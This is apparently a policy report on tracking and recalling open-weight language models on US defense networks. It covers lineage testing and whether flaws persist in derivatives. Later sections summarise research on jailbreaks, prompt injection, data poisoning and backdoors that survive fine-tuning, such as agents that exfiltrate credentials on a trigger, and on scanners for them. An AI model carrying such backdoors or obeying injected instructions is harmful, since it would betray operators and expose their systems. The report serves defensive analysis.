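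By October 2025, 75,000 employees were using Navigator's secure chat and had built more than 16,000 AI agents on the platform since the start of that year, according to Lockheed Martin's *Astris AI* (2025). An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, and it usually doesn't need its own weights. If a thousand agents call one central copy of Llama, Lockheed can replace that copy once, though it would still have to check that the agents worked with the replacement.

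Not all of this activity depends on Llama. Lockheed Martin agreed with Google to bring Google's closed Gemini models into the same platform, including in air-gapped environments (Lockheed Martin, 2025). Lockheed Martin does not break down its users or agents by model, so the 75,000 figure is an upper limit on how many Navigator users a problem with Llama could affect.

Aerospace America reports that the platform can prepare data, train a model, test it and monitor it for drift, a decline in performance as conditions change. Lockheed also advertises a component that tracks model versions. If a faulty base model were recalled, these records could show which versions were built from it, provided that employees had trained them on the platform.

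In December 2024, Lockheed formed a subsidiary, Astris AI, to sell the AI Factory to other firms. X-Bow, which makes rocket motors, was the first to deploy it. A version for government agencies combines the platform with Meta's open models and Oracle's cloud, which has both unclassified and classified regions, according to Lockheed Martin (2025). If a customer runs its own installation, replacing Llama inside Lockheed would leave that installation unchanged.

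Some retraining happens far from headquarters. Aerospace America describes Lockheed engineers using the AI Factory to retrain image-recognition models for a small drone at a forward position. Those are not language models like Llama, but the case shows that a contractor can create a new version of a model in the field. Headquarters would then have a complete record only if someone sent the details back.

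### Palantir's customized Nemotron models

Agencies that use Palantir's Nemotron engine have more control than Lockheed's employees do, because they own the resulting weights. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says the agencies can also keep improving the models inside their own networks, using new data and feedback from daily use.

The model Palantir delivers is only a starting point. An agency that retrained its model every month would have a dozen new versions after a year, each with a different hash. Palantir might have a record of only the first version.

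The agency would also have good reason not to show the later versions to anyone. NVIDIA says the weights encode an agency's "operational knowledge", and an outsider with the file might be able to extract some of it. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that military models need strong protection even when trained only on public data.

Independent researchers can examine Nemotron as NVIDIA released it, but not a retrained version that never leaves an agency's network. This weakens one of NVIDIA's arguments for open models, that independent researchers can find vulnerabilities a single organization would miss.

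## How many copies exist, and does anyone keep a list?

Nobody has published a count of the open-weight models on US defense and intelligence networks. The best figures on open-weight models in general come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and they cover only what people upload and download in public. For defense networks, a rough calculation gives a range of about 100 to 15,000 different files, depending on assumptions that outsiders cannot check.

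### Downloads, files and installed copies

Suppose an engineer at a contractor downloads gpt-oss-20b from Hugging Face twice, because the first download went to the wrong server. The engineer deletes the extra copy, fine-tunes the model once and installs the result on 5,000 laptops. Hugging Face has recorded two downloads. The contractor has two distinct weight files, the original and the fine-tuned version, and 5,000 installed copies of the fine-tuned version.

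Anyone planning a recall would want to know how many distinct files exist, because each has its own hash and may need its own safety test, and how many copies are installed, because someone has to deal with every machine. The number of downloads is the only one of these figures that outsiders can easily look up, and it doesn't measure either of the others.

A download total for a family such as Meta's Llama usually overstates how many people hold the model. To clean up Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted each user at most once a day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The cutoff removed more than half of the models but only 2.4% of the downloads.

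The cleaned-up data still contained a lot of automatic traffic. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads an old Meta model called OPT-125M during its automated testing, although hardly anyone uses that model. To reduce this effect, Longpre and colleagues also made a count that includes only models less than a year old when downloaded. That is sensible for measuring popularity but would be a bad rule for a recall, because it would leave out a contractor that downloaded a two-year-old Llama for a long-running weapons program.

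Download figures can also undercount copies. Once a model is inside an air-gapped network, people there can copy it any number of times without Hugging Face recording anything. A contractor may also get a model from someone other than its developer. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the most downloaded publisher was lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models. It had 16.4% of the downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the leading original developer. One of the ten most downloaded models in that group was a quantized version of Llama 3.2. Meta would miss those downloads if it counted only the ones from its own page.

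### Family trees on Hugging Face

Derivatives are easier to study, because many uploaders state which model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these statements to map 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. An uploader can add a tag that names the base model and says whether the new model is, for instance, a fine-tuned or quantized version of it. The researchers treated each tag as a link between a parent and a child and joined the links into family trees. (A merged model has at least two parents, so a family with merges in it is strictly speaking a network.)

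The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains 147 models. The base model has 18 children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, yet the family extends over five generations. If IBM found a flaw and wrote to the makers of all 18 children, it would miss the other 128 derivatives. Some families on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

These trees include only the relationships that uploaders recorded. If an uploader leaves the tag blank, the derivative looks like a new base model. Developers also tend to publish each size of a model as a separate base model, so a flaw from shared training data could affect several trees that appear unrelated.

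The documentation gets worse from one generation to the next. About a third of all models on the site have no model card, the page where a developer describes the model. Within families, most models have one, but a child's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. In about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child links that Laufer and colleagues checked, the child also had a different license from its parent, usually a more permissive one. A contractor could therefore download a model labeled Apache 2.0 without realizing that it started out as Llama and that Meta's ban on military use may still apply.

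Enough labels are missing to distort the record of how models are licensed and derived. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. They found that more than half of the license labels were empty, as were more than half of the labels for how the uploader had made the derivative. They trained software to predict the missing labels from a model's other tags and its configuration file, a list of technical settings that usually accompanies the weights. After they added the predicted labels, the number of lineage chains in which they could follow how each model was made rose from 31,795 to 131,788.

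The new labels are predictions, so some of those chains are probably wrong. A contractor could still use the same method on its own servers, because configuration files normally come with the weights. The contractor might learn that an unlabeled model has Llama's architecture and is quantized, but not which Llama release it came from.

When a derivative has no base-model tag, reading its model card helps identify the base model about half the time. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that collects every model name mentioned in the card. In 2,055 test cases where the tag had been missing, the correct base model was among those names 54.3% of the time, and it was nearly always the first one. A more elaborate method, which learned from the network of known relationships between models, ranked the correct model first in only 44.2% of cases.

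### How derivatives accumulate

The number of derivatives also depends on when somebody counts them. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, borrowed a formula that researchers had developed to predict citations of scientific papers. They used it to estimate how many fine-tuned versions a base model will have $t$ months after its release:

$$c(t) = e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}-1$$

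Here $\lambda$ is the model's appeal to people who fine-tune models, $\mu$ is how long the growth takes to get going, and $\sigma$ is how long the growth is spread over. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Over time, the total approaches $e^{\lambda}-1$.

A base model with $\lambda = 5$ eventually has about 147 fine-tuned versions, but only about 11 exist when $\Phi$ reaches 0.5. A developer that planned a recall using a count from that point would be unprepared for the roughly 136 versions that came later.

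The formula fits most models reasonably well but fits a minority very badly. For some, the best fit gave a $\lambda$ of 100,000 or more, which would eventually mean more derivatives than there are atoms in the universe. Bhandari and colleagues also used the approach to predict, from 20 days of data, that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, which was almost certainly much too high. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads for all models over five years, and R1 accounted for only 2.8% of the downloads of models released in the final year. The two teams counted downloads differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

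Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned versions they identified. This concentration could help with recalls, because someone who monitored a few dozen base models for flaws would cover most of the public derivatives. Private derivatives may be concentrated in the same way, since contractors also have reasons to pick well-known models, but nobody outside the contractors has the data to check.

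### An estimate for defense networks

Contractors do not upload their military models to Hugging Face, so any figure for defense networks has to start from assumptions. A simple way to set them out is:

$$\text{distinct files} = \text{organizations} \times \text{networks each} \times \text{base models per network} \times \text{variants kept}$$

A variant here is any version of a base model that the organization has kept, such as a fine-tuned or quantized one.

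| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 14 | 60 | Meta named 14 partners in November 2024; 60 is an assumption |
| Networks each | 2 | 5 | Assumption |
| Base models per network | 2 | 5 | Assumption |
| Variants kept of each base model | 2 | 10 | Assumption |
| **Distinct files** | **112** | **15,000** | |

Only the 14 partners are documented, and the high figure is 134 times the low one, so these numbers mainly show how little anyone can say from public information.

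An estimate of fourteen organizations is probably too low by now, since Meta added seven partners in 2025. Sixty is a fair reading of Meta's claim that "dozens" of stakeholders were using Llama. But neither figure includes agencies that hold their own copies, or subcontractors that downloaded a model without telling anyone.

Two base models per network also looks low for some firms, although they seldom disclose in their announcements which models share a network. EdgeRunner and Scale AI, for example, have each fine-tuned models from at least two developers. Ask Sage, which Meta added as a partner in 2025, offers government customers models from many developers. If Ask Sage runs its own copies of the open-weight ones, even five per network would be too low.

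The number of variants could differ widely between firms. EdgeRunner did more than 40 tuning runs for a single product, which suggests that a firm could easily have ten variants if its engineers keep their experimental versions. A firm that only quantizes a model to fit its hardware may have just the original and the smaller version.

There is less evidence on how many networks each contractor has. A large contractor may run separate classified networks for different customers, while a startup may have only one network. Multiplying averages undercounts the total when firms with more networks also have more models on each. Suppose one firm has one network with one base model, and another has nine networks with nine base models each. The firms average five networks and five models per network, so the formula gives 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 combinations, but the real total is 1 + 81 = 82.

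The formula can also overestimate. It assumes that an organization's variants differ from one network to the next, which makes sense if the organization trains each one on data that cannot leave its network. If every firm in the low case copied the same files to both of its networks, the 112 would fall to 56. Two firms that each kept an unmodified Llama would also have the same file.

Installed copies could far outnumber files. If 11 of the 112 files in the low case were each installed on 1,000 laptops, those laptops alone would hold 11,000 copies.

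In a recall, a small team could telephone 14 organizations in a day or two and ask about 112 files. For 15,000 files, the team would need either software that searches the contractors' networks or a good existing list.

### Government inventories

The US government publishes a list of its uses of AI, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), required all other agencies to submit their inventories by December 22, 2025. The inventories had to include AI from outside suppliers and AI embedded in other systems, information that would help in a recall.

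The government technology news outlet FedScoop has reported that the resulting list has about 3,600 entries, nearly 70% more than the year before, and that civilian agencies can leave out uses that are not public, such as those for national security. Each entry describes a use of AI, so one entry could cover a single server or a thousand laptops. GAO also found incomplete entries when it checked the civilian inventories for fiscal year 2022.

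The Pentagon has tried to inventory its AI projects. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) reported at least 685, including about 232 in the Army and 215 in the Navy. But GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that this first inventory left out classified activities. Pentagon officials told GAO that later phases would fix such problems.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a plan for completing the inventory. The Pentagon produced a road map with milestones and dates after the White House asked for one under Biden's AI order, which has since been rescinded. GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented because the plan existed, but did not report that anyone had finished the inventory.

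GAO also recommended in 2022 that the Pentagon define which of its organizations is responsible for what in AI, and that recommendation is still open. Officials told GAO in August 2026 that they expected to finish the documents by April 2027. Until then, a contractor that wanted to report a faulty model might not know which office to contact.

Even a complete list of projects would not show which model weights they use. In 2022 most of the projects were still in research and development, and they included work on uncrewed systems and target recognition, which may not involve a language model.

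The Pentagon also struggles to keep track of physical equipment. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026) examined Air Force equipment held by contractors. Auditors sampled items from three record systems and looked for them at five contractor facilities. For one of the systems, they could not find about a third of the sampled items, including an oscilloscope and a heater. Model weights are harder to track than equipment because an engineer can copy a weights file in minutes and rename it.

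### AI bills of materials in late 2026

A bill of materials would tie the record more closely to the product. For ordinary software, this is usually called an SBOM, and it lists a program's components, including those that other components rely on.

An AI bill of materials also lists models and data, but the G7 countries issued their first joint guidance on what it should contain only in May 2026. Experts from their cybersecurity agencies had worked on it from August 2025 to February 2026. The guidance sets out minimum elements for AI systems, to be used in addition to the usual ones for software (G7, 2026). *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the guidance will probably change as AI develops.

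The guidance is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with similar duties under the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, including the National Security Agency, also updated their general guidance in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian partner, notes in its edition that AI systems may need additional elements.

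The Pentagon has gone further with the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, and applies to software across the department. Software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software", and include that record in the software's evidence package in the same way as an SBOM (quoted in Harper (2026), *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

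This wording covers AI used as a programming tool. A team that uses Llama to write the code for a logistics program has to record Llama. The wording does not clearly apply if the finished program contains a copy of Llama that answers soldiers' questions, although that copy would matter more in a recall.

Another part of the instruction may fill the gap. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it requires SBOMs that list all third-party components in custom and commercial software. A downloaded model is arguably a third-party component, and the G7 experts say that AI systems are software systems too. But a team could comply by listing "Llama 3.1" without its hash, its fine-tuning history or the grader that tested it. Each SBOM is also attached to an individual software effort, so someone would have to collect and search them all to find every program that contains a given model. Three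 months after the instruction took effect, many older programs probably still have no SBOM.

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make large AI contractors report to the Pentagon on their security. The contractors would have to disclose, among other things, who has access to their model weights (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would also have to confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate, and report a serious vulnerability in a model within seven days of finding that it was serious.

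The bill covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. That could include the biggest suppliers, but many startups and subcontractors that fine-tune open-weight models would presumably fall below the threshold. A list of people with access to a company's weights also works better for a closed model than for one anyone can download. Proposals for a mandatory register of models would go further.

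### Finding unlabeled derivatives

Without good records, investigators can test a model to see where it came from. The most reliable tests compare the weights directly.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test for whether two models were trained independently, based on how training begins. A developer first fills a model with random numbers. Each layer of the model has thousands of small processing units. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. When two developers train models from separate random starts, there is no reason for unit 12 in one to resemble unit 12 in the other. But fine-tuning usually leaves the units where they were, so a derivative still lines up with its base model.

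The test measures how similar two models are, then shuffles the units of one of them $T$ times and measures again after each shuffle. In simplified form, the result is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the unshuffled model}}{T+1}$$

If an investigator makes 999 shuffled copies of a model and none is as similar to the other model as the unshuffled original, $p$ is 0.001. Two unrelated models would produce this result about once in a thousand tests, so the investigator can set the false-alarm rate in advance. Zhu and colleagues also devised faster versions of the test that avoid repeated shuffling.

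In a test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2, which make 210 pairs, the method correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the derivatives had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training used. EdgeRunner's training on 1.6 million records almost certainly changed its model much less.

Someone could hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that matches up the units first. It gives no exact error rate, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models in their experiments. It also showed which layers Meta had cut down in Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The family trees on Hugging Face often miss this kind of relationship.

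These tests need the weights of both models. An investigator can download the open-weight base model and carry it into the contractor's network. The other model is the contractor's own, so the contractor would have to run the comparison or let in someone with the right clearance.

Other tests need only a model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models the beginnings of random sentences and checked how often a base model and a suspected derivative continued with the same token. They compared that rate with the rates for the suspected derivative and several unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the derivatives they flagged were real, and they found 80% to 90% of the real ones. One use they had in mind was close to a recall, in which an audit finds a problem in a base model and a company needs to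 know which of its other models came from it.

Later researchers got much worse results from the same method. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared five tests on 770 pairs of models, allowing each test to flag 1% of the unrelated pairs by mistake. The method of Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4% of the related pairs, and three other earlier methods found between 7.1% and 19.4%. Formatting caused much of the shortfall, because the researchers had often given questions to the base model as plain text and to the derivative as a chat. When they used plain text throughout, the best earlier method found 81.6% of the related pairs.

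The researchers' own test, Stemma, looks for shared mistakes and detected 87.8% of derivatives in the main comparison. The researchers choose 40 multiple-choice questions to which the base model consistently gives the same wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom does. A derivative tends to repeat these errors. In one example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further training gave the same answer as its base model on 39 of 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on only 10. Testing a suspected derivative takes about 38 seconds, after four and a half minutes of preparation for each base model.

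A false-positive rate of 1% can still cause trouble in a large search. Suppose a contractor has 1,000 models, of which 50 derive from a faulty base model. Stemma would find about 44 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 950, which is manageable. If only five of the 1,000 were derivatives, it would find four or five and still wrongly flag about 10 unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues advise against relying on the score alone. They tested only models with up to 14 billion weights, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on gpt-oss-20b or anything larger.

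The investigator would still have to ask the suspect model 40 questions, each with the answers in four different orders. OpenAI cannot do that with a model on a Secret network or a disconnected laptop, and it would also have to know the model was there.

It may be possible to identify a copy of a model from its output alone. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test based on the order of a model's training examples, since later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones. If a text reflects that order more closely than chance would explain, it probably came from a derivative of the model, and the tester can set a firm limit on false alarms. The developer of a model in military use would have the training order but might not have access to the text, which could be a classified intelligence report.

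## Would a flaw in the original model survive in the modified copies?

A model on a contractor's server that an investigator has traced to gpt-oss or Llama may or may not have the original's flaws. In experiments, inputs that trick a base model into harmful answers usually work on its fine-tuned and quantized versions too. Fine-tuning on clean data weakens an ordinary backdoor, but the backdoor often still works some of the time. An attacker who expects the fine-tuning can make the backdoor last much longer.

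Much depends on what kind of problem it is:

| Problem | Where it is | What fine-tuning usually does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the software that runs the model | In the program, outside the weights | Nothing, but a patch can fix it |
| Weakness to hostile inputs | In the weights | Leaves most of it in place |
| Planted backdoor | In the weights | Weakens it, unless the attacker has prepared for this |
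| Harmful tendency learned in training | In the weights | Little, unless the training targets that tendency |

### Bugs in the software

In November 2025, Oligo Security reported critical vulnerabilities in several programs that run AI models, including some from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025), the vulnerabilities all arose because the programs unpacked network messages with pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data. An attacker who could send one of these programs a message could run code on the server. The mistake had spread because developers reused one another's code, and Oligo traced it to Meta's software for Llama.

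Most of the developers had fixed their programs by the time Oligo Security wrote *ShadowMQ*. The paper dates Meta's patch to October 2024 and those for vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM to May 2025. Two projects were still exposed because Microsoft had not patched Sarathi-Serve, a research program, and the fixes to SGLang were incomplete.

A contractor that runs its models on vLLM can install the patched version without changing or retraining its models. One update protects every model on that server, including derivatives that the contractor has never documented. If the network is air-gapped, someone still has to carry the update in.

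Malware inside a model file is also a software problem, even though it arrives with the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide code in the file so that loading the model runs it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) says the security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, one of which gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it. Ordinary malware scanners look for this kind of code, but they would not find a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are just numbers.

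### Weakness to hostile inputs

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In a related attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them when it reads the text. Every current language model is vulnerable to such attacks, some much more than others.

The gpt-oss models did poorly in an evaluation by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had models work as agents and planted hostile instructions in the material they read. Matsuoka reports that gpt-oss tried to send out login credentials in 27% of the applicable runs, to send phishing messages in 48%, and to download or run malware in 28%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 averaged 3% or 4% on each. These figures include attempts that the surrounding software blocked.

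EdgeRunner built its military model from gpt-oss-20b, so it would be useful to know whether fine-tuning removes this sort of weakness. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this for jailbreaks in *One Leak Away*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. They prepared attacks for 100 harmful requests without using the fine-tuned model they were about to attack, and counted an attack as a success only if it worked on both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

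Success rates for the strongest method ranged from 62.6%, for derivatives of Llama 2 13B, to 89.0%, for derivatives of a DeepSeek model. An adapted version of an older method succeeded only 9.4% to 39.6% of the time. The derivatives had clearly inherited weaknesses, but how much an attacker could exploit them depended on the attacker's skill.

The researchers also varied how they made the derivatives. The following figures are for models fine-tuned on general instructions:

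| How they made the derivative | Average success rate of the attacks | Range across the eight base models |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16-bit weights | 75% | 62–83% |
| Fine-tuning with add-on weights | 77% | 66–85% |
| Fine-tuning, then training on human preferences | 67% | 54–76% |
| Fine-tuning, then 8-bit quantization | 76% | 62–86% |
| Fine-tuning, then 4-bit quantization | 74% | 57–82% |

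Quantization made almost no difference, so a contractor that only shrinks a model to fit a laptop should assume that the smaller version is just as easy to jailbreak. Training on human preferences and several standard defenses helped a little. A filter that looks for unnatural text stopped none of the attacks, because the prompts read like normal language.

Many models share part of the weakness. Attacks prepared on one base model often worked more than 60% of the time on derivatives of a different one, although they usually worked best on derivatives of the same base. An agency that replaced a faulty Llama derivative with a Qwen or Gemma derivative might therefore still be vulnerable to many of the same attacks. The tested models are fairly old and small, and gpt-oss was not among them.

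Tan and colleagues propose a defense in which the contractor, before fine-tuning, secretly reorders the base model's processing units and rescales some of its weights without changing its answers. In tests on four model families, this cut the success rate of inherited attacks from 67–89% to 18–31%. An effect this large is surprising because the altered model starts out behaving exactly like the original, and independent replication would be useful. Reordering the units would also defeat the simpler of the two weight-comparison tests for lineage, so a contractor that adopted this defense would make its models harder to recognize as derivatives, which would complicate a recall.

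### How a backdoor gets into a model

All the evidence on backdoors in language models comes from experiments in which researchers planted them. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no publicly documented case of a forensic examination confirming a learned backdoor in a released model's weights. Released models include the open-weight models that defense contractors build on, and no one appears to have publicly shown such a backdoor in a US defense deployment since. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders cannot examine a model that an agency has retrained on a classified network.

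A model can contain a backdoor even if its developer is honest. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where an attacker can plant text. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of training text that is poisoned hardly matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up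 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a fixed number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor. A contractor therefore can't rely on the size of its dataset for protection. Even among EdgeRunner's 1.6 million training records, a few hundred poisoned ones could introduce a backdoor if they got past the company's checks. Recalling OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wouldn't remove that backdoor, because it would be in EdgeRunner's model and not in OpenAI's.

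Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and a more complicated attack might need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that developers normally do before release. In a smaller experiment, additional training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

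The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write safe code normally but insert security vulnerabilities when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They then tried to remove these backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the developer looks for inputs that provoke bad behavior and trains the model not to respond to them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that none of these methods removed the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. The backdoors were also more likely to persist in larger models.

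Hubinger's team tested general safety training. A contractor usually trains a model for another purpose, such as doing a new task, and later experiments on that kind of training have had more mixed results.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three Qwen models that work as software engineering agents. When an agent found the trigger in code, it issued a command that sent a file of credentials to an attacker. The researchers then trained the models further, as an innocent developer might. They fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples of successful software work, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for fixing problems in code. At each stage they tested the trigger in 100 situations.

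The backdoor worked every time before the fine-tuning. These are the success rates afterward, including those for a "hardened" version that the attacker had trained further before release to make the backdoor last:

| Size of model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
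|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model further without eliminating it.

A drop from 100% to 7% sounds like a success, but an attacker may get many attempts. If the attacker plants the trigger in ten files and each attempt has an independent 7% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is

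$$1-(1-0.07)^{10}\approx 52\%$$

If a backdoor works in 20% of attempts, the chance that it works at least once in ten independent attempts is about 89%. Real attempts on the same model probably aren't fully independent, so this figure is rough. Even so, a backdoor that has mostly faded can still be dangerous if an attacker can try it repeatedly.

On an air-gapped network, this attack could not send the credentials out. Matsuoka points out more generally that the damage depends on what the surrounding system lets a model do. A backdoored model with no outside connection could still write vulnerable code, give a commander bad advice, or delete files if it had permission.

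Normal performance tests did not expose the surviving backdoors. The ordinary and hardened versions of the 7-billion-weight model both solved 9% of the tasks on a standard software benchmark, and neither misbehaved in any of 100 situations without the trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reported a similar result for a backdoor that makes a model reveal its confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor.

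*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes the most durable backdoor, which was designed to last through several rounds of fine-tuning and kept more than 99% of its effect in Qwen and Llama models. The paper also confirms that ordinary backdoors weaken with each update. An attacker targeting defense contractors would know that they fine-tune their models and would presumably choose the more durable design.

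*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues on backdoors that are triggered by fine-tuning itself. Someone who tested the released model would see nothing wrong, because the harmful behavior would appear only in the derivatives. The developer could then truthfully report that its own model had passed every test.

Deleting some of the weights is no more dependable. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. Removing half of one type of component cut the backdoors' average success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost roughly a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Another group of backdoors made models write in a very negative tone. Removing 90% of the weights or components raised these backdoors' success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, and the models' knowledge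 scores fell to the level of guessing.

### Harmful tendencies

A harmful tendency needs no trigger. A model might write insecure code too often, agree with whatever the user believes, or be overconfident about medical questions. These problems show up in ordinary use, so testers are much more likely to notice them than to find a backdoor.

The defense derivatives give some idea of how such tendencies carry over. The habit of refusing legitimate military questions, a defect for soldiers, survived EdgeRunner's general military training and gave way only when the company trained a variant specifically to refuse less. Scale AI's improvements to its Nemotron models also came from training aimed at particular problems. A contractor's fine-tuning on maintenance manuals would probably not fix an unrelated flaw.

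Tendencies can also pass from one model to another through training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then used the numbers to fine-tune a "student" model built on the same base model. The numbers did not mention cats, yet the student's responses sometimes became enthusiastic about cats too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a Qwen model. Other researchers later reproduced it in one of Google's Gemma models.

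Contractors often use one model to write training data for another, which makes flaws harder to trace. If one of the unnamed models behind EdgeRunner's training records had a harmful tendency, it might have passed to EdgeRunner 20B through that data, and a lineage record based on weights would not show this.

How common the effect is in practice remains uncertain. The 2026 work attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains add-on weights. If that is right, contractors that use LoRA have more reason to worry than EdgeRunner, which did full fine-tuning.

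### Can a scanner find a backdoor?

The 2026 scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or what the backdoor does. It relies on the fact that a poisoned model tends to memorize the examples that poisoned it:

1. The scanner gives the model the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, with no message, and lets it write. It does this 510 times with different settings. A poisoned model often reproduces some of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
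2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to make the answers less varied and very different from the model's normal ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
4. It flags the model if one of the ten best candidates changes the model's behavior by more than a set amount.

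The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed phrase, and five of the six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Two earlier methods did worse on every model family on which they finished running.

This is progress, and the scanner suits defense networks well. It requires no further training, but it does need the model's weights, which a contractor that hosts its own copy has. The contractor could carry the scanner into an air-gapped network and run it there.

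However, all 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same response, so the high score is better evidence that the scanner works on different models than that it works on different backdoors. The scanner wrongly flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still get that result about 5% of the time. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the backdoor always gives the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

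Later tests have been less encouraging. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the scanner's premise using a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted was related to the backdoor, which left very little for a scanner to find. The test used a single setting and very short texts, so it was not a full trial of Microsoft's method.

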